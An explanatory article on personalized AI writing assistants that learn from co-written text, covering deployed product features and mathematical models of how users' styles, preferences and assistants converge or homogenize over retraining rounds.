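# Personalized assistants trained on text they helped write, and the drift of user preferences

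## How an assistant comes to learn from text it helped write

A personalized assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that adapts its answers and drafts to one user. It needs evidence about that user, and for most people the richest evidence is their own writing, such as sent emails, documents and chat messages. Email programs, word processors and chatbots now offer to draft these same kinds of writing, so the text an assistant uses to learn how a person writes includes more and more sentences that the assistant wrote.

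A related problem on a larger scale is model collapse, the loss of variety or accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on model-generated text. Training an assistant for a single user differs because that user takes part in every cycle. The user reads each draft, changes some of it, writes other things alone, and may pick up habits from the drafts.

Unaided text is text that a person wrote without help from a language model. Co-written text is text that an assistant drafted, completed or edited and that the user accepted, with or without changes. A personal model is a language model adapted to one user by changing either its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the contents of its prompt.

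### One retraining round

Suppose a project manager has to answer a supplier who wants to postpone a delivery. The manager types "say no, politely" and the assistant writes a 120-word draft, using the request, the supplier's message and whatever it has stored about the manager's writing. If it has stored little, the draft will be closer to the generic style, which is how a language model writes when it hasn't been adapted to anyone. The manager deletes the opening pleasantry, corrects a date and sends the rest.

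The email is saved in the Sent folder under the manager's name, alongside emails the manager wrote alone, and an ordinary mailbox doesn't record who wrote which words. Later the assistant reads the folder, or a sample of it, and updates its picture of the manager, which it uses to write the next draft. A retraining round is one cycle of the user writing with the assistant and the assistant then learning from the result. The term also covers assistants whose weights never change, because new material in the prompt can change the next draft too.

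The manager's request and two edits provide information about the manager. The hundred or so words the manager left unchanged are harder to interpret, because the manager may have liked them, not cared, or been short of time. A learning procedure that treats everything in the Sent folder as the manager's own choice counts all three cases as liking.

### Four ways of learning about a user

The most thorough method changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a finished model on the user's texts, so that the model gives a higher probability to each next word in them. A full copy of a large model for every user would be expensive, so developers often train a small adapter instead. In the common low-rank form, a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns stays fixed. Training produces two thin matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), and the personal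 model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. With *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*.

The standard training procedure gives every word in the training file equal weight and does not distinguish the user's words from the assistant's. If a share α of the words comes from the assistant, training pulls the adapter toward a mixture of (1 − α) parts user and α parts assistant.

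Retrieval takes less compute than training and doesn't change the model's weights. When the user asks for a draft, a search component selects a few past texts by topic, recipient or date and adds them to the prompt as examples to imitate. Every co-written example also brings some of the assistant's own wording into the prompt, and an email accepted in the morning may be used this way the same afternoon. That wording is easier to remove than it is after training, because the search can no longer find an email once the user deletes it, whereas an adapter trained on that email is still influenced by it until someone retrains the adapter.

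An assistant can also keep a written profile of the user, sometimes called a memory, with entries such as "prefers short paragraphs, rarely opens with a greeting". The assistant can influence this profile because it may have helped write the texts the profile is based on, and because a language model usually writes the profile itself. The model's choice of what to note and how to phrase it then shapes every later draft. An entry can also remain after its source is deleted. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a conversation with the chatbot does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

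The remaining method learns from the user's reactions to suggestions. An accepted draft counts as a success. When the user edits a draft, a training procedure can compare it with the final version and infer that the user prefers the final version. This seems the cleanest signal of the four because it records what the user did with the assistant's words, but it is limited to reactions to what the assistant offered. If a user would have written a two-line refusal but gets three long ones to choose from, their choice will be recorded only as a preference for one long refusal over the other two.

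### What deployed products read

ChatGPT combines a profile with retrieval. Its Memory feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The newer version continually updates a summary of this material.

The same product writes text in many of the places it reads from. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for August to October 2026 include an add-in that drafts and revises text in Microsoft Word, and a plugin that prepares or sends messages through Apple Messages, by default after the user approves them. The notes also describe tasks that start when a Gmail or Slack message arrives and can, for example, draft next steps after a client gives feedback. In October, OpenAI released a beta feature in Codex, its coding tool, that predicts the user's next message. The user can press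 Tab to accept the prediction and edit it before sending, and it then appears in the conversation as the user's message.

OpenAI limits what Memory takes in based on the kind of source and its sensitivity. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, certain app calls, sensitive sources and research workflows can block new memories. OpenAI doesn't state there, on its Memory page or in its rules for connected Google services whether text that ChatGPT drafted counts as evidence about the user.

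A user can do some of the sorting by hand. ChatGPT may list the chats, files or emails behind a personalized answer, and where the control exists, the user can mark one as not relevant. Temporary chats create no memories, but a draft written in one is still saved in the user's mailbox once the user sends it, and ChatGPT can use a connected mailbox as a source.

OpenAI is more explicit about weights. It generally does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, except for conversations that a user submits as feedback, material the user copies or uploads into a chat, and app data included in ChatGPT's response. The last exception can apply to drafting, because a draft that reuses lines from old emails is a response containing app data. If the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is off, OpenAI does not use app data for training even when it appears in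 a conversation. This kind of training changes a model that all users share. The personalization OpenAI describes on these pages works through what the model reads before it answers, and none of the pages describe weights belonging to a single user.

The feature that fits the subject most closely is OpenAI's Writing Style, which was in limited testing in September 2026. A user of the social network X posted about its setup screen on September 4, and Stuff, a South African technology site, quoted the offer to "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps". Relaying the news site BleepingComputer, dev.ua reported in *ChatGPT will be able to mimic the user's style through connected applications* that testers can supply samples from messaging, documents and email, and that the supported services include Slack, Google Drive and Notion.

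"Referencing examples" suggests retrieval rather than fine-tuning, though a phrase on a setup screen is weak evidence. Neither the release notes up to October 30 nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* up to October 26 have an entry for Writing Style, so they don't explain how the feature chooses its samples or whether it skips the ones ChatGPT drafted.

Other products ask users to describe their own writing. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* explains how Outlook users can identify what makes their emails sound like them, such as a liking for bulleted lists, and then tell Copilot in Settings to follow those habits. Old emails don't enter directly this way, but a user who rereads last month's sent mail to find out "how I write" may end up describing Copilot's writing instead of their own. The email program Superhuman advertises an AI that "automatically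 adapts to your unique voice and tone" and also has settings for details such as greetings and sign-offs.

People also build profiles by hand. In the University of Maryland's *Email Style Exercise*, participants connect their email to ChatGPT, or paste in 10 to 15 recent sent messages, and get a style guide and a reusable prompt to save for later drafts. The guide changes only when its owner repeats the exercise, so text the assistant helped write can influence it only then. A continually updated memory can absorb such text without the user deciding to update it.

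### A mailbox after one year

Stuff predicts that GPT-written text will fill Writing Style's store of samples until the drafts no longer sound like the user. The article includes no data, but some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen.

Suppose a mailbox holds 1,000 unaided emails when its owner starts using an assistant, and the owner then sends 100 emails a month, 60 of them co-written. After a year, 720 of the 2,200 emails in the mailbox, or 33%, are co-written, so an assistant that learns from the whole mailbox still learns mostly from unaided text. For an assistant that learns only from the last six months of email, the co-written share reaches 60% after half a year of use and stays there. The share in the whole mailbox rises more slowly toward 60% and reaches 42% after two years.

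The difference also affects retrieval. Five emails drawn at random will include at least one co-written email 99 times in 100 if they come from the last six months, and about 86 times in 100 if they come from the whole mailbox.

The error in a profile built from 60% co-written text depends on how much the co-written emails differ from what the owner would have written, so it isn't necessarily 60%. Suppose the owner's unaided sentences average 12 words, sentences in the generic style average 18, and the owner never shortens a drafted sentence. If all emails have the same number of sentences, the average sentence length is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 18 = 15.6 words in the six-month profile and about 14 in a profile of the whole mailbox.

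Later rounds need not make this worse. If the assistant now matches its profile exactly and drafts at 15.6 words, the next six months of mail average 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 15.6, or about 14.2. The error keeps shrinking each round because the 40 unaided emails a month bring the average back toward 12. If each draft instead lands halfway between the profile and the generic 18, the average settles permanently near 14.6. In this toy case, the lasting error comes from an assistant that still drafts partly in its generic style despite its profile, and the co-written text in the mailbox carries that error into later rounds.

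Stuff mentions watermarking AI-written responses as one repair and locking the sample on the date the user connects the account as another. If the user in the example connects the account on the first day, the locked sample contains only the 1,000 unaided emails. If they connect it after a year of drafting with another tool, a third of the sample is already co-written. A locked sample also becomes outdated, because people's writing changes even when they write alone. The arithmetic above ignored this by assuming that the user's unaided sentences would always average 12 words.

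### A changed picture and a changed user

Distortion is a gap, in any direction, between the assistant's picture of the user and the user as they are now. It is separate from change in the user, which is a difference between the user now and the same user earlier.

An assistant's profile of a user can become inaccurate even when the user's preferences haven't changed. In the mailbox example, the owner's profile after a year records an average sentence length of 15.6 words, but when the owner writes an email without the assistant, the sentences still average 12. The owner has been accepting the assistant's longer sentences because they were good enough.

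An owner's writing can also drift while the profile stays accurate. After a year of reading and sending drafts, another owner writes sentences averaging 15.6 words when working alone, and hasn't noticed the change. The profile also records 15.6, so a test against the owner's current unaided writing would find no error. A profile based on a sample locked on the first day would now be wrong by 3.6 words.

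Only new text written without the assistant can distinguish these two cases. The recent emails in both mailboxes may look alike, and comparing them with old emails shows the same change in each.

Preference drift is a change in what a user wants, chooses or approves of, and it can happen independently of changes in their writing style. Someone may come to want a friendly paragraph at the top of every email the assistant drafts, while still writing two-line emails by hand.

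Homogenization means that the differences between people's texts, or between their personal models, shrink. This can happen whether or not the models are accurate. For example, suppose two colleagues' unaided sentences average 10 and 20 words. If their profiles record 15 and 25, both are wrong by five words, but the difference between them is unchanged. If the profiles record 14 and 16 while the colleagues still write as they did, the profiles are wrong and have also converged. If the colleagues' own unaided averages have moved to 14 and 16, those same profiles are accurate. Measuring how similar personal models have become therefore cannot by itself establish whether any of them misrepresents its user.

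As of December 2026, no known study has followed real users through several retraining rounds and measured changes in both the users and their models. Such a study would have to collect unaided writing from each participant at the start and after every round, and keep a copy of the personal model from each round for comparison. It would also need a second group whose assistant learns only from unaided text. People change how they write for ordinary reasons, such as a new job or a new boss, and without that group researchers couldn't tell how much of the change came from the loop. A third group, writing without any assistant, would show how much people drift anyway.

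## Models in which writer and assistant move toward each other

No one has run the whole loop with real users, but it can be modeled mathematically. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) wrote equations for both halves of the loop, in which writers pick up habits from an assistant's drafts and the assistant learns from the writers. They found that if an assistant learns only from its own user, both end up with the style the user preferred all along. This result assumes that the user's preference never changes, and the outcome can be very different if it does.

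### The two update rules

In the model, a style is a probability distribution over linguistic features, such as word choices or sentence constructions. If the only feature were whether an email opens with a greeting, one person's style might be 80% "greeting" and 20% "no greeting". A distribution works better here than a single typical value because people write differently to a boss than to a friend.

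Each writer has a current style *p* and a preferred style *r*, which is the style they keep returning to whatever the assistant suggests. The assistant's output has a style *q*. In each retraining round the writer moves first:

*p*′ = (1 − α)*p* + α[(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*]

The rate α is how far the writer's habits shift in one round. The weight λ, which Thejaswi and colleagues call conformity, is how much of the writer's target comes from the assistant. The writer moves toward *r* alone when λ = 0 and toward the drafts' style alone when λ = 1.

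Then the assistant updates:

*q*′ = β*q* + (1 − β)[ρ*p*′ + (1 − ρ)*P*′]

Each assistant keeps a share β of its old style and learns the rest from people. A share ρ of what it learns comes from its own user, and 1 − ρ comes from *P*′, the average style of all users. The share ρ therefore measures personalization, from 0, where every assistant receives the same data, to 1, where each learns only from its own user.

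Averages follow the same rules as the distributions behind them, so sentence length can again serve as an example. Suppose a user writes and prefers 12-word sentences, and the assistant starts at the generic average of 18. With α = 0.1, λ = 0.5, β = 0.25 and ρ = 1, the user's target in the first round is 15 words, so their average rises to 12.3. The assistant's average then falls to 13.7, most of the way to the user's.

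In the equations, the assistant learns from *p*′, the writer's own style, as if it could read only what the writer wrote alone. This simplification matters for co-written text because a real mailbox also contains assistant drafts that the user accepted unchanged.

### How the model measures diversity

To compare two writers, Thejaswi and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For styles *p*₁ and *p*₂, let *x* be their midpoint, (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2. Then

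JS(*p*₁, *p*₂) = ½ KL(*p*₁‖*x*) + ½ KL(*p*₂‖*x*)

where KL(*p*‖*x*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all features *k* of *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*x*ₖ). The result is 0 for identical styles and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, for styles with no feature in common.

Suppose one person opens 80% of emails with a greeting and another opens 20% with one. Their divergence is about 0.193. If they move to 60% and 40%, the gap shrinks to a third, but the divergence falls to 0.020, about a tenth of what it was. For similar styles, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap.

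The diversity of a group is the average divergence over all pairs of writers. When diversity falls, the group is homogenizing. Diversity measures how much writers differ from each other at one moment, so it doesn't track how any one writer changes over time.

### One assistant for everyone, or one each

Thejaswi and colleagues work out where writers end up with three kinds of assistant. If writers share an assistant with a fixed style *q*₀, each writer settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*₀. The writer's distance from that point is multiplied by 1 − α each round, so with α = 0.1 it halves about every seven rounds. If everyone has the same λ, the differences between writers shrink to 1 − λ times the differences between their preferred styles.

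If developers retrain the shared assistant on everyone's writing, its original style eventually disappears. Each writer then settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*\*, where *q*\* is the average of everyone's preferred styles, weighted by 1 − λ. People who resist the assistant therefore have the most influence on its final style. Suppose two colleagues prefer sentences of 10 and 20 words, and the first has λ = 0.9 and the second λ = 0.5. The assistant settles at 18.3 words. The first colleague ends up at 17.5, and the second moves only from 20 to 19.2.

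When λ is the same for everyone, retraining a shared assistant shifts all writers by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Retraining personal assistants changes these differences to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the differences between the writers' preferences, a larger fraction than 1 − λ whenever ρ and λ are both above zero. The table applies these formulas to the same two colleagues, now with λ = 0.5 for both and an assistant that starts at 18 words.

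| Assistant | Colleague who prefers 10 words | Colleague who prefers 20 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | 14 | 19 | 5 |
| Shared, retrained on both | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5 |
| Personal, ρ = 2/3 | 11.25 | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| Personal, ρ = 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

In the third row, the personal models settle at 12.5 and 17.5 words, so they differ from each other less than their users do.

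### What the simulation measured

Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors with ten abstract features for 200 rounds, and repeated the simulation 100 times. They drew each author's α at random between 0.05 and 0.5 and each λ between 0 and 1, and set β to 0.25. Diversity began at about 0.175. After 200 rounds with personal assistants, it was about 0.057 with ρ = 0 and 0.171 with ρ = 1. Diversity is measured in squared distances, so this threefold difference means that authors with fully personal assistants (ρ = 1) were roughly 1.7 times as far apart as those with ρ = 0.

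At the intermediate setting, ρ = 2/3, diversity settled near 0.095 among the writers and near 0.041 among their personal models. In all these runs, diversity fell below its final level in the first few rounds and then partly recovered. The personal models all start from the same base style, so they pull every writer toward the same point until training makes the models different from one another.

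With fully personal assistants (ρ = 1), every author's writing changes even though diversity returns to 0.171, almost its old level. The program drew each author's starting style and preferred style independently, so authors move from the first toward an unrelated one. Diversity recovers because the new styles are as varied as the old ones.

### Why the user's preference wins

When ρ = 1, the assistant learns only from the writer, so once both styles stop changing, the assistant's style must match the writer's, and *q* = *p*. The writer's rule then becomes *p* = (1 − λ)*r* + λ*p*. Subtracting λ*p* from both sides and dividing by 1 − λ gives *p* = *r*, which does not depend on the assistant's starting style, α or β.

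Only *r* is fixed, and each round mixes a little of it back into the writer's style. All the other steps in the loop average *p* and *q* with each other. Over enough rounds, the repeated influence of *r* outweighs the one-time influence of the assistant's starting style, even if λ is 0.99.

The user's average can take many rounds to return to their own preference. For the user who prefers 12 words and an assistant that starts at 18, with α = 0.1, β = 0.25 and λ = 0.9, the two rules raise the user's average to about 12.7 words within three rounds. It then falls back slowly, and the remaining distance to 12 halves about every 71 rounds, or six years if the assistant updates once a month. With λ = 0.5, it halves every 14 rounds.

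### A writer with no preference to return to

The proof fails at λ = 1 because it would require dividing by zero. Thejaswi and colleagues exclude this case from their results for retrained assistants, and note that the shared assistant's formula also fails if every author has λ = 1. The calculation below is not in their paper, but it uses only their two rules, with λ = 1 and ρ = 1.

In each round the writer covers a share α of the gap between the two styles, so *p*′ = *p* + α(*q* − *p*). The assistant then closes part of what is left, and the new gap is

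*q*′ − *p*′ = β(1 − α)(*q* − *p*)

The gap shrinks by the same factor every round, so the writer's total movement is the sum of a geometric series. As a share of the original gap it comes to α/[1 − β(1 − α)], which is the same as

α/[α + (1 − β)(1 − α)]

This is the weight of the assistant's starting style in the blend they both settle on, and the writer's starting style makes up the rest. With α = 0.1, the assistant's weight is 13% when β = 0.25 and 53% when β = 0.9. A writer who starts at 12 words with an assistant at 18 would end at 12.8 words in the first case and 15.2 in the second.

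The difference comes from how quickly the assistant learns. With β = 0.25, it reaches the user's style before the user has moved far. With β = 0.9, it moves about as slowly as the user does, so they meet near the middle. In both cases the user's change is permanent, since a user with λ = 1 has no preference that would bring them back.

### An assistant that keeps drifting back

So far the generic style has entered the loop only once, as the assistant's starting point, but in real products it can keep returning. An adapter or a prompt changes how a base model writes, but the base model itself stays generic, and a developer may replace it with a newer generic model. The mailbox arithmetic included this effect by placing each draft halfway between the user's profile and the generic 18 words.

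A small change to the assistant's rule has the same effect. Let *g* be the generic style and *b* the strength of its pull at each update. With ρ = 1, the rule becomes

*q*′ = (1 − *b*)[β*q* + (1 − β)*p*′] + *bg*

This extension and the figures derived from it are again not from the paper. With λ = 1, the writer and assistant can stop changing only when *p* = *q*, and the new rule then requires *q* = *g*. Both therefore end at the generic style however small *b* is, and *b* affects only how fast they get there. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, the distance to *g* eventually halves about every 55 rounds if *b* is 0.1, and about every 540 rounds if *b* is 0.01.

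For λ below 1, the writer settles between *r* and *g*. The assistant settles a fraction *s* = *b*/[1 − β(1 − *b*)] of the way from its user to *g*. The generic share of the writer's final style is then λ*s*/(1 − λ + λ*s*). The table gives this share for β = 0.25.

| Conformity λ | Weak pull, *b* = 0.01 | Stronger pull, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 57% | 93% |
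| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A fixed preference still helps, but it no longer brings the writer all the way back. The outcome depends on whether the generic pull is stronger than the writer's remaining attachment to *r*.

A close match between assistant and user can hide a change in the user, as with the mailbox owner whose writing drifted. With *b* = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the user who prefers 12 words settles at 12.7 and the assistant at 13.4. With λ = 0.9, they settle at 15.2 and 15.6. The assistant fits its user better in the second case, although that user has moved much further from the 12 words they prefer.

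The same equations can include co-written text. Suppose a share *c* of what the assistant reads is its own drafts, which the user accepted unchanged. Learning from these drafts has the same effect as keeping more of its old style, so β rises to β + (1 − β)*c*. If 60% of the text is co-written, as in the six-month mailbox, a β of 0.25 becomes 0.7. Without a generic pull, a writer with a fixed preference and λ below 1 still returns to *r*, but more slowly. With *b* = 0.1, this increase in β raises the writer's generic share from 11% to 21% at λ = 0.5 and from 54% to 71% at λ = 0.9.

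### A preferred style that moves

Fixed anchors have a longer history in research on opinions. In a model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, people repeatedly average their opinions with other people's while staying partly attached to an opinion of their own, which the overview *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes as "fixed and private". This attachment normally prevents full agreement. Modelers usually take the fixed opinion to be the one the person held at the start. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains that they assume outside circumstances had formed it beforehand.

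That assumption is doubtful for someone who has used an assistant for years, because the assistant's drafts helped form their taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that people construct their preferences partly by interacting with adaptive technology, so developers shouldn't treat those preferences as fixed targets.

The opinion models suggest what happens when the anchor moves. In *Intransigence or compromise*, Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) study a series of discussions in which people's final opinions in one become their anchors for the next. In one example, one person starts at 1 and four people start at 0, and each gives their anchor a weight of one tenth. The first discussion brings them to 0.28 and 0.18, which leaves a tenth of the original difference. The next leaves a hundredth, and in the version without voting, all five eventually converge to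 0.2. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) gives general conditions under which people who never fully agree on a single issue reach consensus over a sequence of issues.

The equations can be extended further in the same way, so that the writer's preference *r* moves 1% of the way toward their current style each round. With α = 0.1, β = 0.25 and ρ = 1, this does little harm if there is no generic pull. A writer who starts at their preferred style ends at a blend in which the assistant's starting style has a weight of about 1% when λ = 0.5 and 6% when λ = 0.9.

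With a generic pull, *g* is the only fixed point of reference in the loop, and the writer, the assistant and the preference all converge to it for any λ above zero. If *b* is 0.1, the distance to *g* eventually halves about every 160 rounds for λ = 0.9, and about every 700 for λ = 0.5. At one round a month, those are 13 years and 58 years. A fixed *r* is therefore a reasonable approximation for a year-long study if preferences move this slowly, but a poor basis for conclusions about where the loop ends. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) includes a similar drift of preferences in a model where users select among outputs.

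### Fixed tastes and generic text

Even when tastes stay fixed, the text people send can become more uniform. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model users who know exactly what they want but must make an effort to explain it. Each user decides how much to tell a shared AI, which returns a compromise between the user's description and the population's average taste. People with common tastes accept the default draft. Those with less common tastes explain more, and those with the rarest tastes write alone if they are better off doing so.

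Castro and colleagues then retrain the AI on the text users end up with. If everyone has to use the AI, and tastes are spread symmetrically over a limited range, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds, even though users' tastes don't change. As outputs grow more alike, the AI gives less weight to each user's description, until users no longer find it worth the effort to describe what they want. If users can instead write alone with a fixed amount of effort, the variety of outputs never falls below a positive minimum.

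This result differs from that of Thejaswi and colleagues partly because the AI learns from text its users accept, which can be far from what they like, and partly because all users share the AI. Castro and colleagues treat personalization as a way to reduce the effort of explaining to the AI what a user wants. That slows the loss of variety, and if the effort falls fast enough, variety recovers completely. They add that exposure to AI output might also reshape preferences, which "could compound the mechanism we identify".

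### Why writers might conform too much

Conformity has a large effect in all these calculations, and Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much of it people would choose. In their game, each author gains from writing close to the standard style, which readers find easy to follow, and loses by departing from their own preferred style. Authors may also value being distinguishable from others. An author who moves toward the standard makes it harder for the others to stand out, but doesn't bear that loss.

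Suppose every author gives a weight of 3 to the reward for standard writing, 1 to the penalty for leaving their own style, and 1 to the value of standing out. Each author would choose λ = 2/3, but the group would be better off at λ = 1/2, where diversity, measured by squared distance, would be 2.25 times as high. If nobody values standing out, the level each author chooses is also best for the group, so the convergence does no harm.

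This argument applies only to a shared assistant that is never retrained. It also assumes that authors depart from the standard style in unrelated directions. If two authors depart from it in the same direction and one then moves closer to it, the other can become more distinctive.

Thejaswi and colleagues chose the values in their simulation for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Their model describes linguistic form, so it doesn't address whether people's arguments or opinions also converge. It also omits the influence of colleagues, reading and institutional rules on how people write, and keeps each person's λ constant. They propose long-term studies of writers to measure these quantities. The equations cannot show whether a typical user's generic share would be closer to 1% or 93% until someone estimates α and λ for real users and the generic pull for real assistants.

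## Models in which the user picks drafts and the picks become training data

In the averaging model, an assistant that learns only from one user with a fixed preference ends up writing the way that user likes to write. Accepting or rejecting whole drafts has a different effect, called selection. Rejected drafts never reach the Sent folder, so an assistant trained on that folder learns from each kind of draft in proportion to how often the user accepted it.

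Suppose an assistant writes plain and polished drafts in equal numbers, and the user accepts 90% of the polished ones and 75% of the plain ones. Out of 200 drafts, the user sends 90 polished and 75 plain ones, so the odds of polished to plain rise from 1 to 1.2. If the assistant writes each new round of drafts in the proportions the user last sent, and the user's acceptance rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds by 1.2. After ten rounds the odds are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and 86% of drafts are polished. After twenty rounds the share is 97%, although the user would still accept 75% of plain drafts.

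Selection compounds a small difference in how often the user accepts each kind of draft, until one kind is nearly gone. Averaging could not produce this result. If the user's own emails were half plain and half polished, and the assistant's drafts started with the same split, the averaging model would leave both unchanged.

Selection also cannot introduce anything new, because a type of draft with a share of zero still has a share of zero after multiplication. Real users can bring in new wording by editing a draft or writing their own, but most mathematical models of selection assume that users only pick from the drafts offered.

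### A fixed preference over many rounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed the general case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset. In the mathematical version, a user sees *K* outputs and picks output *x* with probability proportional to exp(*u*(*x*)), where the reward *u*(*x*) measures how much the user likes it, and the next model is trained on the picks.

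Each round multiplies an output's share by a factor *H*, which is above 1 for outputs that win more than their share of comparisons and never exceeds *K*. If a user sees two drafts at a time and picks the polished one 59% of the time when only one is polished, the odds of a polished draft grow by a factor of about 1.2 per round. If the same user could choose among a very large number of drafts, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.44 per round, and polished drafts would reach a 97% share after ten rounds.

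Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward keeps rising until the model produces only the best-liked of the outputs it could produce at the start. When *K* is very large, *t* rounds of picking have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots on people's ratings. That method penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, and here the penalty's weight is 1/*t*, so it weakens with every round.

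On average, the user gets more of what they like. But the reward depends only on the draft, not on the request or the recipient, so the model cannot represent someone who wants polished emails for clients and plain ones for close colleagues. An assistant that learned separately for each kind of recipient could preserve both styles.

Selection can also favor something that nobody meant to choose. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and kept the images that a classifier was most confident about. The rule didn't single out any class, but the classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A user who picks the draft with the fewest mistakes could likewise push the assistant toward the kind of email it writes most reliably.

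*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who filters the outputs before users pick from what is left. If the two sides share some favorites, only those survive. If they share none, users choose among the developer's favorites, so when the developer prefers polished drafts, a user who likes plain ones would end up picking the plainest of the polished ones. Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides' favorites differ, no procedure of this kind can at once preserve both sets, give both sides equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model.

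The developer's advantage depends on the simplifying assumption that each new model matches the developer's selection exactly. If both sides' choices instead multiplied the odds in every round, their order wouldn't matter and the stronger preference would win. For example, if the developer multiplied the odds of polished drafts by 1.2 and the user divided them by 1.3, the odds would fall each round.

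### A preference that follows the output

In October 2026, Wei, Xie and colleagues added user preferences that change over time in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They describe each output *x* by a list of features φ(*x*), such as its topic or tone, and the users' preference by a vector *w* with one number per feature. The reward is the inner product of φ(*x*) and *w*, so it is higher when the output's features better match the preference. Users pick *x* with a probability proportional to exp(τ × reward), where τ sets how sharply they favor higher rewards. If one draft has reward 1 and another has reward 0, users pick the first 73% of the time when τ = 1 and 99.3% when τ = 5.

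If *m*(*x*) is the share of *x* in the model's output, retraining gives

*m*′(*x*) = (1 − η)*m*_ref(*x*) + η*m*(*x*)*H*(*x*)

A share η of the training data consists of picks. The rest is reference data, which comes from outside the loop and has a fixed mix *m*_ref. The preference then moves a fraction δ of the way toward *v*, the average features of the retrained model's output:

*w*′ = (1 − δ)*w* + δ*v*

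Like the writer with λ = 1 in the averaging model, these users have no preference of their own to return to.

The following example uses these rules with τ = 1, δ = 0.1, a very large number of drafts to choose from and no reference data. A user starts out indifferent between plain and polished drafts, and the assistant starts out writing 60% polished ones. The user gets slightly used to polished drafts and picks them slightly more often, so the assistant writes more of them. Their share reaches 80% after ten rounds and 96% after fifteen, whereas it would have stayed at 60% if the user's preference were fixed. If the assistant had started at 40% polished, the same user would have ended up receiving plain drafts and preferring them.

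Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any single output can be a final state, in which the model produces nothing else and the user's preference points entirely toward it. An output with a large enough head start is certain to reach that state, which they call winner lock-in. For options as distinct as plain and polished, their proof requires the winner to start with more than 87.5% of the output and the user's preference to start close to it. The example locked in from 60%, so lock-in can happen under much weaker conditions than the proof requires.

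### What reference data changes

Reference data adds the same mix in every round, so the influence of the starting point can fade. In the first example, selection multiplies the odds of polished drafts by 1.2. If half of each training batch is reference text, and that text is half plain and half polished, the assistant settles at 54% polished whether it started at 50% or 99%. If reference text makes up a tenth of the batch, the assistant settles at 77%.

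*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that, for fixed preferences, there is a single outcome if the reference share is above (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of drafts the user compares. The threshold is one half for two drafts and three quarters for four. In the limit of unlimited drafts, any reference share above zero is enough, as long as the reference data contains some of the best-liked outputs. The stricter condition probably reflects the method of proof, since it would be odd for the real requirement to rise toward 100% as drafts are added and then vanish in the limit. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below the (*K* − 1)/*K* threshold.

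In these models, a tiny difference in taste can reverse the result when there is no reference data. If each round multiplies the odds of polished drafts by 1.001, the assistant eventually writes only polished drafts, and if the factor is 0.999, it eventually writes only plain ones. If half of each batch comes from reference data split evenly between the two styles, the share of polished drafts settles very close to 50% in both cases.

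### Airplanes, cats and sports stories

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions with simulated users, using a classifier to identify each output's features and the choice rule to pick outputs. The main experiment used a CIFAR-10 image generator and a preference that was initially only for airplanes. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, the rule selected 5,000, and the model trained on a 5,000-image mix of picks and reference photographs in the ratio being tested. The sharpness τ was 5, and the preference moved 1% of the way toward the output each round.

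When the model trained only on picks, airplanes rose from about 10% of its output to over 95%. When the initial preference was for cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. When 90% of each batch came from an even mix of real photographs, the classes stayed close to equal from both starting points. When only half of each batch came from that mix, airplanes leveled off at around 50%.

An appendix reports the same experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news stories in four categories. With a preference for sports and no reference data, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. Science and technology stories also took over when they were preferred. Reference data reduced the concentration, but the shares fluctuated from round to round, and GPT-2 produced an uneven mix even when it trained only on reference data. The categories were topics,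 so the experiment doesn't show whether a writing style would take over as easily.

The equations predict the direction of change better than its speed. At τ = 5 and with unlimited choice, they predict that airplanes would go from 10% to 94% in a single round. The takeover was slower in the experiment, possibly because the rule picked half of all candidates, which left much less room for choice.

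The preferences also had little time to change. At 1% per round, 82% of the starting preference remains after 20 rounds. With 90% reference data, the run that started on airplanes and the run that started on cats ended with similar images but still had very different preferences. This supports the prediction that the model's output stabilizes, but testing whether preferences also converge would require many more rounds or faster drift.

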